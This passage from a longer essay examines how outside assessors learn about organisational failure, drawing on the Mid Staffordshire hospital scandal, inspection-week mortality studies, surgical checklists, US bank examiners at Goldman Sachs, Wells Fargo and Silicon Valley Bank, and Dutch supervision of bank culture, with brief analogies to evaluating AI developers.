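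Two other bodies were closer to the hospital. The local primary care trust, which bought care on behalf of residents, had few measures of quality and relied partly on the Commission's annual ratings. The regional health authority was not worried until it saw a published death rate in 2007, and it then accepted the trust's assurance that it was investigating. Francis found that the hospital's managers were readier to trust favourable outside assessments than to make their own. The trust's opinion of itself therefore fed into a rating that local purchasers relied on and managers took as evidence that they were doing well, so several bodies appeared to agree about Stafford while having little independent evidence between them.

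### What patients and staff knew

Relatives of patients at Stafford took soiled sheets home to wash. Some stayed through the day to clean and feed the patients because they feared nobody else would. About half of the patients and families who gave Francis oral evidence described problems with food and drink, including meals that staff placed out of reach and later took away untouched. In A&E, receptionists with no clinical training decided which patients looked urgent, and they couldn't see the waiting room from their desk. Nurses in the emergency assessment unit had not been trained to read the heart monitors, which were sometimes switched off.

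Government policy required hospitals to see A&E patients and move them on within four hours. To meet the target, managers took doctors away from seriously ill patients to treat minor ailments, and staff moved patients to an unstaffed area to "stop the clock". Francis also heard persuasive evidence that people had tried to fabricate records. An auditor who checked only the waiting times would have counted patients moved to the unstaffed area as meeting the target.

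Francis found that many staff had raised concerns about the standard of care and that managers ignored them. Incident reports repeatedly mentioned low staffing, but staff thought managers discouraged such reports, and they rarely heard what had happened to the ones they filed. Some described an atmosphere of fear, and consultants had largely withdrawn from dealing with management. Patients kept quiet because they were afraid of upsetting the nurses they depended on.

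Staff and patients could have told an assessor some of this. In a 2006 survey, only 27% of the trust's staff said they would be happy to be cared for there, against 42% nationally. Most of the doctors whom the Healthcare Commission later interviewed would not have wanted a relative treated at the trust, but most non-clinical staff thought the care was good, so an assessor who interviewed mainly administrators would have been reassured. In the Commission's own 2007 national survey of inpatients, Mid Staffordshire was in the worst fifth of trusts on 39 of 62 questions, including those on overall care and on respect and dignity. The Commission rated the trust "good" despite having these results.

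The board of directors knew less than the ward staff, partly because of how managers reported complaints. Patients had written about unanswered call bells, missed medicines and people left in soiled beds. Managers sorted these complaints into categories such as "communication" and "quality of care" before they reached the board. Staff often investigated complaints about their own area. Francis found a series of similar complaints, each answered with an action plan that would have prevented a later incident if carried out. An auditor could have found a complaints procedure, a reply to each complainant and a plan attached to many replies.

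### How a death rate led to an investigation

In April 2007 Dr Foster, a company linked to a research unit at Imperial College London, published a guide that compared death rates between hospitals. Its measure was the hospital standardised mortality ratio:

ratio = 100 × (deaths observed / deaths expected)

A statistical model uses patients' ages, diagnoses, other illnesses and similar factors to estimate how many deaths to expect, so a hospital is not penalised for treating sicker people. Mid Staffordshire's ratio for 2005/06 was 127, or 27 more deaths for every 100 that the model expected. Its ratio over the three years from 2003 to 2006 was the fourth highest in England.

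The trust set up a group to look into the figure, and the group put much of its effort into showing that poor record-keeping was to blame. This was plausible, because the trust's records were poor and incomplete records can raise the ratio without any change in care. Suppose a hospital has 125 deaths, exactly as many as a model would predict from complete records. If its clerks fail to record patients' other illnesses, the model may predict only 100 deaths, and the ratio rises from 100 to 125. The way to test the explanation was to read the notes of patients who had died, but the trust's reviews of them were neither objective nor thorough. The Commission's investigators found substandard care in notes that the trust had already reviewed.

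The Commission had begun its own monitoring of death rates in 2007. It eventually received 11 alerts about the trust, six from the Imperial College unit and five from its own analysts. Four arrived after the investigation had begun. Many alerts are due to errors in the data, and the Commission closed most cases once a trust had explained itself, but Mid Staffordshire's replies lacked the detail to support its claim about record-keeping.

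Local people were also protesting by then. Julie Bailey, whose mother had died in the hospital, wrote to a local newspaper in December 2007 and founded a campaign called Cure the NHS. The Commission gave the trust's poor answers and the public's concerns as reasons for opening a full investigation.

Its analysts found ratios between 127 and 145 for adult emergency patients in the three years to 2007/08, with a less than 5% probability that chance explained them. Deaths after planned admissions were not unusually high. That pattern fits bad emergency care better than careless record-keeping, although emergency patients also tend to have more illnesses that a clerk could fail to record.

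Francis took advice from two independent experts and concluded that nobody could safely infer any particular number of avoidable deaths from these statistics. He still thought the statistics had required a serious investigation. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, although an assessor can't tell from it what is wrong or whose fault it is.

The investigators interviewed more than 300 people, read over 1,000 documents, examined the notes of 30 patients who had died, and visited wards unannounced. They found deficiencies at virtually every stage of emergency care, and their report was one of the most critical in the history of the NHS. The Commission also rated the same trust "good" for an overlapping period, based on self-assessment and indicators. A second team using either method might have reached the same result as the first, so the two methods differ mainly in validity.

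There are reasons to discount some of the second result. Investigators looking for failure tend to find it, and the 103 patients and relatives who contacted them, 99 of whom were critical, were not a representative sample. Of the 966 members of the public who contacted Francis, a substantial minority had only praise. Nobody cross-examined the witnesses at his inquiry, and several directors complained that the Commission had ignored recent improvements. But many of the complaints dated from before the Commission published its report, the staff who came forward tended to confirm them, and the poor inpatient survey results did not depend on volunteers.

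### Seeing the problem and acting on it

In December 2002 the Commission for Health Improvement, the Healthcare Commission's predecessor, published a review of the trust. The reviewers expressed concern about the number of nurses, asked for better privacy and dignity for patients, noted that clinical data were poor, and advised the trust to develop an open and learning culture. The review identified, in general terms, much of what investigators would find six years later, including the weakness in the culture, but it had little lasting effect.

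In 2006 the trust set out to save £10 million, about 8% of its turnover, and cut more than 150 posts, including nursing posts. A new director of nursing arrived that December and immediately saw that the trust needed to work out how many nurses its wards required. Her review, finished in March 2008, showed that the trust had already been short of nurses when it made the cuts. At the end of that month the board, which by then knew that an investigation was coming, agreed to pay for more nurses.

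Problems went unseen in the ratings and the filtered complaints, but the response to the 2002 review and most of what happened over staffing were failures to act on known problems. The chair gave Francis a list of serious deficiencies that she and the other non-executive directors had known about. They had tended to treat a new chief executive or committee structure as a sufficient response and to leave the details to managers. Closer auditing would have done little for directors who already knew. They needed someone with the authority to demand a date for the extra nurses and to return on that date to check.

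Regulators had such powers but used them late. On 3 March 2009, about two weeks before the investigation's findings became public, Monitor appointed an interim chair and directed the appointment of an interim chief executive. Monitor said it had worked closely with the Healthcare Commission from the start of the investigation. The A&E department had improved sooner, after the Commission's letter of May 2008. The trust immediately set up a group to oversee emergency care, and later hired consultants and nurses. Investigators who found a danger and demanded urgent action achieved more there than the annual ratings had.

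Ministers initially refused a public inquiry into the regulators. In 2009 one minister told Parliament that independent regulators existed to give the public confidence that someone would investigate its concerns. Francis's first inquiry had no remit to examine the regulators, so he recommended a further investigation of them. His 2013 report found that each had tended to assume another was monitoring the quality of care, and that the NHS as a whole had put its own business ahead of patients.

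### Deaths during inspection weeks

Stafford is a single case, chosen because it went wrong. Larger studies have examined whether outside inspection makes any difference to patients in ordinary hospitals. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, inspects them without announcing the date. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, used these visits as a natural experiment. At 1,984 hospitals inspected between 2008 and 2012, they compared patients admitted in the week of a visit with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after it. All the patients were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly serves people over 65. Since patients didn't time their admissions around inspections, the two groups should have been alike, and they were on the characteristics the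 researchers could measure.

Of the 244,787 patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the 1,462,339 admitted in other weeks. After adjustment for small differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). To check whether the gap was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real gap was larger than 99.5% of the shuffled ones. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks, an adjusted difference of 0.38 points.

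The overall effect is small, about one fewer death for every 830 admissions. If inspection caused it, it prevented about 290 deaths among patients admitted in those weeks, with a confidence interval of about 25 to 540. The improvement disappeared when the inspectors left, so ordinary practice in these hospitals was slightly worse than the same staff could manage in the same buildings.

Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Rates of *Clostridium difficile* infection, deaths after cardiac arrest and two standard measures of patient safety did not change significantly. Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suggested intense observation had made clinicians more vigilant in general, because the benefit didn't seem to come from anything the inspectors focused on. If so, an inspector could have checked every item on her list without noticing the change that mattered most.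 She would also have seen the hospital performing slightly better than usual, even though she arrived unannounced.

The Joint Commission replied that hospitals should find out what they do differently in inspection weeks and do it all year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*. This advice is reasonable if the difference is a procedure, but harder to follow if the difference is attention, which people may not be able to sustain year-round.

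Even with an effect of this size, visitors can still find serious failings in hospitals. In September 2008, after months at Stafford, investigators were still finding patients whom staff had assessed or managed unacceptably.

### Accreditation and the surgical checklist

Accreditation may also permanently improve a hospital, as managers prepare for a visit and correct what the inspectors find. The evidence is mixed. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and five reported none. Some of the favourable studies found fewer deaths in hospitals that complied closely with the standards than in hospitals that didn't. A well-run hospital is likely to be good both at meeting standards and at keeping patients alive, so this association doesn't show that meeting the standards prevented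 deaths. The studies that found lower mortality also came from only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish.

Two national studies had opposite results. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that after hospitals gained accreditation, fewer of their heart attack and stroke patients died within 30 days. Hospitals that met the criteria for patient care also had lower death rates than those that didn't. Comparing the same hospitals at two dates can't easily separate the effect of accreditation from the effects of everything else that improved in between.

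In Mexico, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a comparison group to deal with that problem and found no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. One type of bloodstream infection became less common, but hospital deaths may have risen. The researchers wondered whether accredited hospitals had begun to attract sicker patients, but doubted that this was the whole explanation because deaths from heart attacks rose too.

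Lam and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2018) compared American hospitals accredited by private bodies with hospitals reviewed by state inspectors instead. They found no significant difference in death rates and only slightly fewer readmissions at accredited hospitals. Patients at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than patients at hospitals with other accreditors. The study suggests that patients learn little more from a private accreditor's certificate than they would from a state inspection. It can't show that inspection is useless, because all of the hospitals were inspected.

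The history of the surgical safety checklist is a simpler test of how much a ticked box is worth as evidence. The World Health Organization (WHO) designed the one-page list, which surgical teams go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Among other things, team members confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and introduce themselves by name. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths and complications fell sharply after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. Health authorities in many countries then made it compulsory.

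Ontario was one of the places that did so. Urbach and colleagues compared operations in the province's hospitals shortly before and after each hospital adopted the checklist, and in 2014 they reported no significant reduction in deaths or complications. The hospitals themselves claimed their teams used the checklist in nearly every operation.

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an accompanying editorial that the teams had probably not been using the checklist properly. Any benefit has to come from what people do when they reach an item, because ticking a box can't prevent an infection. In the 2009 study, local leaders trained the teams and researchers tracked the results. A province can require a completed form from every hospital far more easily than it can require a nurse to interrupt a surgeon.

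The two studies' results may also differ for other reasons. The 2009 study had no comparison group, so part of its improvement may have come from staff being observed or from other changes at the time. Surgery in Ontario was already fairly safe, which left less room to improve, and a short follow-up could miss the effect of a habit that takes a year to form. The two studies still show that reported compliance can be almost complete without a measurable benefit. An auditor who counted completed forms could not have told Ontario from a province where the checklist was working.

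### Problem-sensing and comfort-seeking

After Stafford, researchers studied how other English hospitals dealt with bad news. For a 2014 study of culture and behaviour in the NHS, Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues used interviews, surveys, board minutes and long periods of observation on wards and in meetings. They found excellent and poor care in the same organisations, sometimes on neighbouring wards. They also found that staff had to satisfy overlapping demands from many outside bodies. A single verdict on a hospital's culture would have hidden much of the variation in care.

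Their most useful contrast is between two ways senior managers seek information. Problem-sensing managers look for weaknesses. They use several sources of data, listen to patients and junior staff, visit wards unannounced, and assume there may be problems even when the figures are good. Comfort-seeking managers look for reassurance. They rely on a narrow set of measures, concentrate on satisfying regulators, and treat staff who raise concerns as complainers.

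Stafford's board fits the second description closely. It accepted favourable ratings at face value and looked for procedural explanations when the death rate was high. However, anyone can apply such a label once a hospital has failed, and Silbey made the same complaint about theories of high-reliability organisations. An assessor needs to be able to draw the distinction before a failure. One way is to pick an unwelcome result from the past year and see what managers did first. At Stafford they checked the codes when they could have read the notes with an open mind. Managers at an AI developer face a similar choice when a safety test gives an alarming result, since either the test or the model may be at fault. Doubting the test is reasonable if somebody examines the model as thoroughly.

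In related work, Graham Martin, Lorna McKee and Dixon-Woods wrote about "soft intelligence", meaning what an organisation learns from information that is hard to classify or count, such as a cleaner's remark that people on one ward always seem frightened. Managers in their study valued such information but often tried to make it systematic, by adding it up, checking it against other data or gathering it on scheduled walks round the wards. This could remove the detail that made it informative. The same happened to complaints at Stafford, where a letter about a patient left in a soiled bed was counted as one more case under "quality of care".

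An outside auditor needs evidence that she can record and defend, and a remark in a corridor is neither representative nor easy to verify. She can still use such a remark to decide where to look, just as the mortality ratio led investigators to the wards at Stafford although it proved nothing about care there.

### Inspection by experts

The Care Quality Commission replaced the Healthcare Commission in April 2009. At first many of its inspectors were generalists who might visit a hospital one day and a care home the next. After the 2013 Francis report, the commission appointed a chief inspector of hospitals and began trying to assess culture directly, sending large teams that included doctors, nurses and people who had used the services. The teams spent days on site, talked privately with staff, and asked whether each service was safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led. They then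 rated it on a four-point scale from "inadequate" to "outstanding".

The new inspections produced better information, but it is less clear that they improved care. A 2018 evaluation by the University of Manchester and the King's Fund, a health research charity, found that hospitals often began making changes before inspectors arrived, and that what happened afterwards depended heavily on the relationship between inspectors and managers. Effects on measured performance were small and mixed. In a 2019 study of acute hospitals, Castro-Avila and colleagues found no clear effect of inspection on rates of harmful falls or pressure sores. Good wards prevent these harms through routine attention, so their rates are a fair test, although inspectors might have improved things that nobody counted.

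Large expert teams were also expensive, and the Care Quality Commission later changed its model. It stopped most routine inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, then brought in a single assessment framework for every kind of service and reorganised its staff into mixed teams. In 2024 the government asked Penny Dash, a doctor who chaired an NHS body in London, to review the results. She found that the regulator was doing far fewer inspections than before the pandemic, that some services had gone years without a rating or had never had one, and that many inspectors lacked experience of the services they were judging. Some published ratings combined findings from inspections several years apart. Dash also thought the framework gave too little weight to whether treatment worked.

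The Care Quality Commission accepted the main criticisms. It has since moved to restore chief inspectors and specialist teams for each sector, and in 2025 it consulted on replacing the single framework with separate ones for different services. If it completes these changes, hospital inspection will again depend mainly on the judgement of people who have worked in hospitals, as it did after 2013.

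## Bank examiners who worked inside the banks

Even the large expert teams that England sent into its hospitals after 2013 left after a few days. American bank supervisors assign teams of examiners to the largest banks all year, and many have desks inside the bank. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to these examiners, whose record gives some idea of what constant access achieves. Official reviews and one set of secret recordings suggest that examiners often noticed signs of trouble long before the public did. Whether anyone acted on these signs depended heavily on the habits of the examiners' own agencies.

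### Who the examiners are and what they can do

The two most relevant federal agencies here are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve. The OCC, part of the Treasury, supervises national banks such as Wells Fargo. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, and some banks directly. It works through 12 regional reserve banks, and the one in New York supervises much of Wall Street.

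The New York Fed (2014) said it had a dedicated team of 12 to 40 people for each of the largest firms. Before 2011, the staff stationed inside a bank were mostly generalists who called in specialists as needed. According to Bernstein and Geier (2014), in *Inside the New York Fed*, a reorganisation then moved the specialists into the banks too. The generalists studied how the bank made money, while specialists in subjects such as credit or legal compliance continuously examined their own areas. Each specialist reported to both a manager in their specialism and the senior Fed official at the bank.

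A bank must by law give the New York Fed any document it requests, so the Fed's examiners depend less on goodwill than most auditors do. In return, the examiners keep what they learn confidential, partly because news of a bad finding could start a run on the bank. Unlike readers of an audit opinion, depositors and shareholders usually don't find out what the examiners thought.

Examiners set out their conclusions in a letter to the bank. They issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA) for a problem the bank must correct. The Federal Reserve also has a more urgent version for problems that need immediate attention. Examiners grade the bank as a whole from 1 (best) to 5. If the bank doesn't correct a serious problem, its regulator can impose a fine or a cease-and-desist order, which lists the changes the bank must make.

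An examiner can't take these steps alone. A committee at OCC headquarters reviews every enforcement action against a large bank, and officials in New York and Washington review the New York Fed's conclusions in several rounds. These reviews protect a bank from a careless or eccentric examiner, but they also give colleagues several chances to soften a finding.

### David Beim's report on the New York Fed

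In the spring of 2009, William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim to find out why it had missed the financial crisis. Beim was a finance professor at Columbia University and a former banker. Dudley gave him eight senior staff to help and let him ask anyone anything, on condition that the results stayed secret. The team interviewed dozens of employees, and Beim wrote a 27-page report.

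Beim concluded that the biggest obstacle to good supervision was the New York Fed's own culture. Examiners feared making mistakes or contradicting their superiors. Managers insisted on consensus, and each layer of review weakened the findings. Some staff thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and so had been slow to look for problems or press for a response. One supervisor told Beim that within three weeks of starting the job he had seen "capture" set in, meaning that the bank had won over the people overseeing it. Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused.

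Beim also told Bernstein and Geier that Fed officials had noticed risks building up before the crisis and had given long presentations about them, but nobody ended a meeting by proposing what to do next. In 1997 he had advised the New York Fed to monitor banks continuously instead of relying on one examination at the end of the year. More monitoring would not have helped with risks that officials had already discussed.

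Beim was describing a regulatory culture, meaning the supervisor's own norms about what counts as a serious problem, how much evidence an examiner needs before raising it, and what happens to her if she insists. This is the assessor's equivalent of a safety culture. By 2014 the New York Fed had an ethics office, a hotline and an ombudsman for staff with concerns, but an examiner deciding whether to speak up would also consider what had happened to the last person who did.

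Secrecy probably made Beim's report more accurate, since the staff had less reason to protect the institution's reputation. It also prevented outsiders from asking what the New York Fed did in response. Dudley thanked Beim, who never heard from him again on the subject. The report became public only in 2011, when a commission investigating the crisis released it among hundreds of other documents, and almost nobody noticed. The New York Fed maintains that it built Beim's recommendations into the 2011 reorganisation.

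Like any inquiry after a disaster, the report is subject to hindsight, because employees already knew the outcome when they explained what had happened. Beim also examined no other supervisor for comparison, so he couldn't show that the New York Fed was more deferential than agencies whose banks came through the crisis well.

### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Beim had urged the New York Fed to hire experts who would contradict their bosses, even if some had "disruptive personalities". In October 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, and placed her inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed fired her about seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made the recordings public in 2014.

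Many of the recordings concern a deal with Banco Santander, a Spanish bank that needed more capital to satisfy European regulators. Santander would transfer some shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would hold them for a few years and then return them. This reduced the capital Santander needed, but Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, thought it did not make Santander any safer. He put Goldman's fee at $40 million and called the deal "legal but shady". Goldman told the examiners about the deal on a Friday afternoon in January 2012 and completed it that Sunday.

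The New York Fed's general counsel had warned Silva against asserting powers that the Fed didn't have. Segarra then found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to obtain the Fed's agreement. When the examiners raised it, a Goldman executive said the clause was only for the firm's own benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards one examiner worried that they had pushed too hard and might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals. The team discussed sending a letter of concern that would require nothing of Goldman, but it isn't clear from the recordings whether they sent it.

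A visiting auditor would probably have learned of the deal months later, if at all. The examiner's worry was also reasonable. The law obliged Goldman to answer any question, but a right to documents helps only those who know which documents to ask for. Examiners who rely on a firm to volunteer information have a reason to be gentle with it, apart from friendliness or ambition.

Segarra's own dispute was over her conclusion that Goldman had no policy for handling conflicts of interest. The week before her dismissal, her boss spent 40 minutes trying to persuade her to change that conclusion. She offered to submit her finding and let her superiors overrule it, but he wanted her to change it first.

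The New York Fed "categorically" rejected the allegations about its supervision. It said that it had dismissed Segarra solely for her performance, that she had never worked as an examiner before, and that senior colleagues had taken her concerns about the policy seriously. Segarra sued, but a judge dismissed the case because the facts didn't fit the law she had sued under. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015, so no court decided whether the New York Fed had retaliated.

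The recordings can't settle that question either. Some colleagues found Segarra abrasive. That could be a fair reason to dismiss her, or it could be how an outspoken examiner looks to a cautious team. She chose what to record, journalists chose what to quote, and confidentiality rules limited what the Fed could say in reply. The recordings are better evidence of how the team talked, because nobody else in the room knew about the recorder. They also raise a problem with measuring reliability. If managers settle disagreements before anyone submits a finding, the finished reports will show examiners agreeing even if they privately reached different conclusions.

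### What examiners knew at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo wanted its branches to sell each household an average of eight financial products. To meet their targets, some employees opened accounts without customers' knowledge and forged signatures. Other employees reported the misconduct through the EthicsLine, an internal phone and web service. From 2005, the bank's board received regular reports showing sales misconduct as the largest category of complaint. The OCC's examiners had the same reports from early 2010 at the latest.

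After fining Wells Fargo in 2016, the OCC had staff from outside the examination team review its own files. The dates below come from that review, *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), and from a later audit of the OCC by the Treasury's inspector general, *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020).

| Date | What examiners learned or planned | What they did |
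|---|---|---|
| December 2009 to January 2010 | Staff had filed hundreds of complaints about colleagues gaming sales incentives | Asked the head of community banking, who said the culture encouraged valid complaints |
| March 2010 | The bank lacked a company-wide system for managing complaints | Issued an MRA |
| July 2010 | The EthicsLine was due for review | Read 14 cases of various types and found the process satisfactory |
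| September 2010 | They knew of no assessment of the risks of the eight-product goal | Recorded this without taking adequate action |
| July 2011 | They had planned a 66-day review of pay below executive level | Spent 20 days on the bank's internal audits of pay instead |
| May 2013 | The branch incentive scheme was complex and they were short of staff | Reviewed it at a high level and tested no complaints |
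| October 2013 | The complaint system was still incomplete | Closed the 2010 MRA and tracked the remaining work under a broader one |
| January 2014 | After press reports, the bank told them it had dismissed 30 people | Scheduled a review of sales practices for the next fiscal year |
| May to June 2015 | Los Angeles sued the bank, and examiners learned that 230 people had left | Examined sales practices at once and issued five MRAs |

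The explanation that examiners heard in January 2010 should have worried them. If the complaints were valid, hundreds of employees had correctly reported misconduct. The bank's report for the end of 2009 listed 667 cases and 242 dismissals or resignations over incentive gaming, more than one departure for every three cases. A healthy willingness to complain might explain the number of reports, but it can't explain why so many employees left. The examiners could have asked the bank to find out what was driving the misconduct, but the OCC reviewers found no evidence that they did.

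The July 2010 sample was also weak. By the same arithmetic as for the invented safety sign-offs, 14 clean cases drawn at random would still allow for up to about 19% of cases having been mishandled. The examiners chose these cases by judgement, so even that limit didn't apply. They were also checking whether the bank handled complaints properly, when the more important question was why there were so many. The accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited the EthicsLine process in 2008 and found no material weakness, but a complaints process can work well while the behaviour people complain about continues.

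Reviewers disagree about why the examiners closed the 2010 MRA. The OCC faulted them for closing it before the bank had fully corrected the problem. Treasury OIG reported that the bank had met the MRA's most significant requirements as originally written, and that expectations had since risen. Both accounts may be right. The bank did build a central complaints system, but it didn't cover the employee reports that had first attracted the examiners' attention.

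When Treasury OIG's auditors asked the examiners why they had not acted sooner, several cited what was normal in banking and at Wells Fargo. They said that deposits had never been a high risk, because banks don't fail over them, and that thirty dismissals seemed trivial in a workforce of about 200,000. Wells Fargo also had a good reputation, and its managers' answers seemed "reasonable and unrehearsed". Not all of the delay was cultural. The examiners set their plans 6 to 18 months ahead and needed approval from senior officials to change them, and they were understaffed and busy with two other orders against the bank. But Treasury OIG pointed out that under the OCC's own handbook, examiners could change plans during the year and were supposed to test some controls even in low-risk areas.

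The bank also misled the examiners. In a 2020 settlement with prosecutors, Wells Fargo admitted that leaders of its branch business had played down the sales pressure and the size of the problem during the 2015 examinations. The OCC alleged that the business had in fact been dismissing 1,000 to 2,000 people a year for sales misconduct. Examiners didn't get the full number despite their constant access, although the figures they had in 2010 already justified a proper investigation. *Los Angeles Times* reporters, who had no right to inspect the bank, learned about the forged signatures from current and former employees.

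### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners at Wells Fargo never fully investigated what they had noticed, but those at Silicon Valley Bank identified serious weaknesses and wrote many of them down. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly once they became worried. The bank failed on 10 March 2023.

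The Federal Reserve published a review seven weeks later. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), staff who had not supervised the bank wrote the review, with full access to the files, internal messages and the colleagues involved. They acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight and might reach different conclusions with more time. In a covering letter, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, first blamed the bank's managers and board, then wrote that supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve (2023)).

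The review found that supervisors had been slow to recognise how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. When they did identify weaknesses, they didn't do enough to make the bank fix them. Examiners had noticed problems with its management of interest-rate risk at several annual examinations but issued no formal finding until November 2022. When the bank failed, it had far more open findings than comparable banks, and supervisors were still preparing a stronger, though informal, agreement with its managers.

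Barr attributed part of the delay to a shift in the stance of supervisory policy. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. No formal policy required this, but they had picked up the expectation from internal discussions and their colleagues' behavior.

This is also the hardest part of the review to verify. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on bankregblog, called such conclusions the most interesting in the review and "the most nebulous". The shift had mostly happened before Barr took office in 2022, so he was criticising his predecessors as well as his staff. Employees explaining a failure may also prefer to blame the atmosphere. The case has less to do with examiners' presence inside banks than the others do, because for most of its growth Silicon Valley Bank was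 much smaller than the banks with large resident teams. Still, the Fed had the findings and the power to act on them.

### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

Supervisors reasonably object to this kind of evidence. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, a collection of remarks by mostly unnamed people, one contributor points out that examiners constantly nudge banks to measure something differently or tighten a control, but that hardly anyone notices, even inside the bank, and the public sees only the occasional failure. Another remarks that "no one knows about the disasters you've avoided", while supervisors get the blame when things go wrong.

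Suppose examiners find a potentially fatal weakness in each of 100 banks. They get 95 to fix it, and the other five fail. Investigators then review those five failures and find in each case that examiners had warned the bank but hadn't pressed it to act. A reader who saw only these investigations would conclude that examiners never follow up, although they did in 95% of cases. For the same reason, we can learn how supervision fails from reviews of Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank, but not how often.

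These supervisors are defending their own profession, and like anyone else, they have trouble proving that they prevented a disaster. Economists have found ways to test the claim without knowing which disasters would have happened. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) used records of how Federal Reserve examiners spent their time. The largest banks in each Fed district receive extra attention, so a bank may get more hours than a similar bank elsewhere simply because the other banks in its district are smaller. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

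Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied what happened when supervision suddenly weakened. In 1983 the office that oversaw savings and loan institutions in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its staff stayed behind. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The office had moved for reasons unrelated to their condition, so this is fairly strong evidence that examiners had been limiting their risk-taking.

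Many state-chartered American banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, so both agencies judge the same bank by the same rating scale. This allows a direct test of whether the supervisor's own norms matter. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule is fixed, the difference can't be explained by federal examiners getting worse banks. The comparison can't show which agency was right in a particular case, but states with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures.

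The evidence therefore favours close supervision on average, and suggests that the agency's toughness matters as well as the hours its examiners work. None of these studies isolates the effect of basing examiners inside the bank. They measure losses, lending risk and failures, so a study of this kind could have counted the supervision of Wells Fargo as a success, because the bank stayed solvent throughout its scandal.

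## Banks whose culture was assessed directly

The Dutch central bank deliberately looked for evidence about banks' culture, whereas examiners at Wells Fargo came across such evidence while checking other things. After the financial crisis of 2008, the central bank decided it couldn't judge a bank from its accounts and formal structure alone, and in 2010 it began assessing how directors behaved. According to *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019), the central bank gave two employees seven months to read the research on organisations, and recruited four organisational psychologists, two specialists in managing change and two lawyers.

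Some people inside the central bank objected that this was consultants' work and a long way from facts and figures. The team later explained its method to supervisors in other countries in De Nederlandsche Bank's 2015 book *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*.

### How the Dutch assess a board

Most of the assessments concern the people who lead the company. Dutch financial companies typically have a management board of executives, who run the company, and a supervisory board of outsiders, who oversee them. The assessors usually start with a worry about one of these boards. They read about the company's market, structure and earlier problems, then turn the worry into a question. At one large institution, for example, they couldn't tell which board was really in charge.

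They then choose one major decision, such as an acquisition or a new product, and work out how the board reached it. A director can answer a general question about openness with a platitude, but will find it harder to be vague about who objected to a particular acquisition and what happened next. Before the interviews, the team meets the board and acknowledges that it is awkward to ask for candour from people who can't refuse the assessment.

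The assessors read the minutes and analyses behind the chosen decision. Each director fills in a questionnaire about their own behaviour and the board's. Some have instead sent a CV or a letter saying they don't understand the questions, but the assessors generally insist on the questionnaire. They may also survey employees at all levels, asking, for example, whether managers live up to the company's stated values.

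The method relies mainly on interviews with directors and staff. Interviewers ask for stories about what people actually did, and look for contradictions between those stories and what the company claims to do. They also listen for odd or repeated words. On one board, directors kept mentioning "respect". The interviewers asked each of them what it meant, and concluded that the directors were still too polite to one another to criticise proposals plainly.

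Late in the assessment, two assessors usually sit in on a board meeting. They watch who speaks and for how long, whom the chair calls on, and whether anyone disagrees, and pay little attention to the business under discussion. They accept that one meeting can't support a major conclusion, and use it to check the view they have formed from the other evidence.

Each interviewer first sorts the evidence alone. The team then compares notes and accepts a pattern of behaviour only if several kinds of evidence support it. Supervisors who took no part in the assessment, including some from the Dutch markets regulator, question the team's conclusions before and after it finalises them. The team also has to connect each pattern to a risk. A forceful chief executive is not a finding in itself, but would become one if directors had stopped asking questions and were approving purchases the bank couldn't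 afford.

At the end of the assessment, the team gives the board a colour rating. Green means the supervisors see no need to intervene for now. Orange means there are serious risks that usually haven't yet caused major financial trouble. Red means the board doesn't recognise its own risky behaviour, so supervisors take formal action and press for quick changes. They prefer to deliver the findings in person because they doubt that a written report changes how people behave.

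The challenge sessions resemble the discussions in which Australian nursing-home inspectors argued over each standard, and they should catch conclusions that go beyond the evidence. But the challengers hear the team's account of that evidence, so they can't easily notice what the team overlooked. To measure reliability, the central bank would need to send a second team to interview the same directors separately, because other interviewers might have taken "respect" at face value.

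### Whether Dutch banks changed

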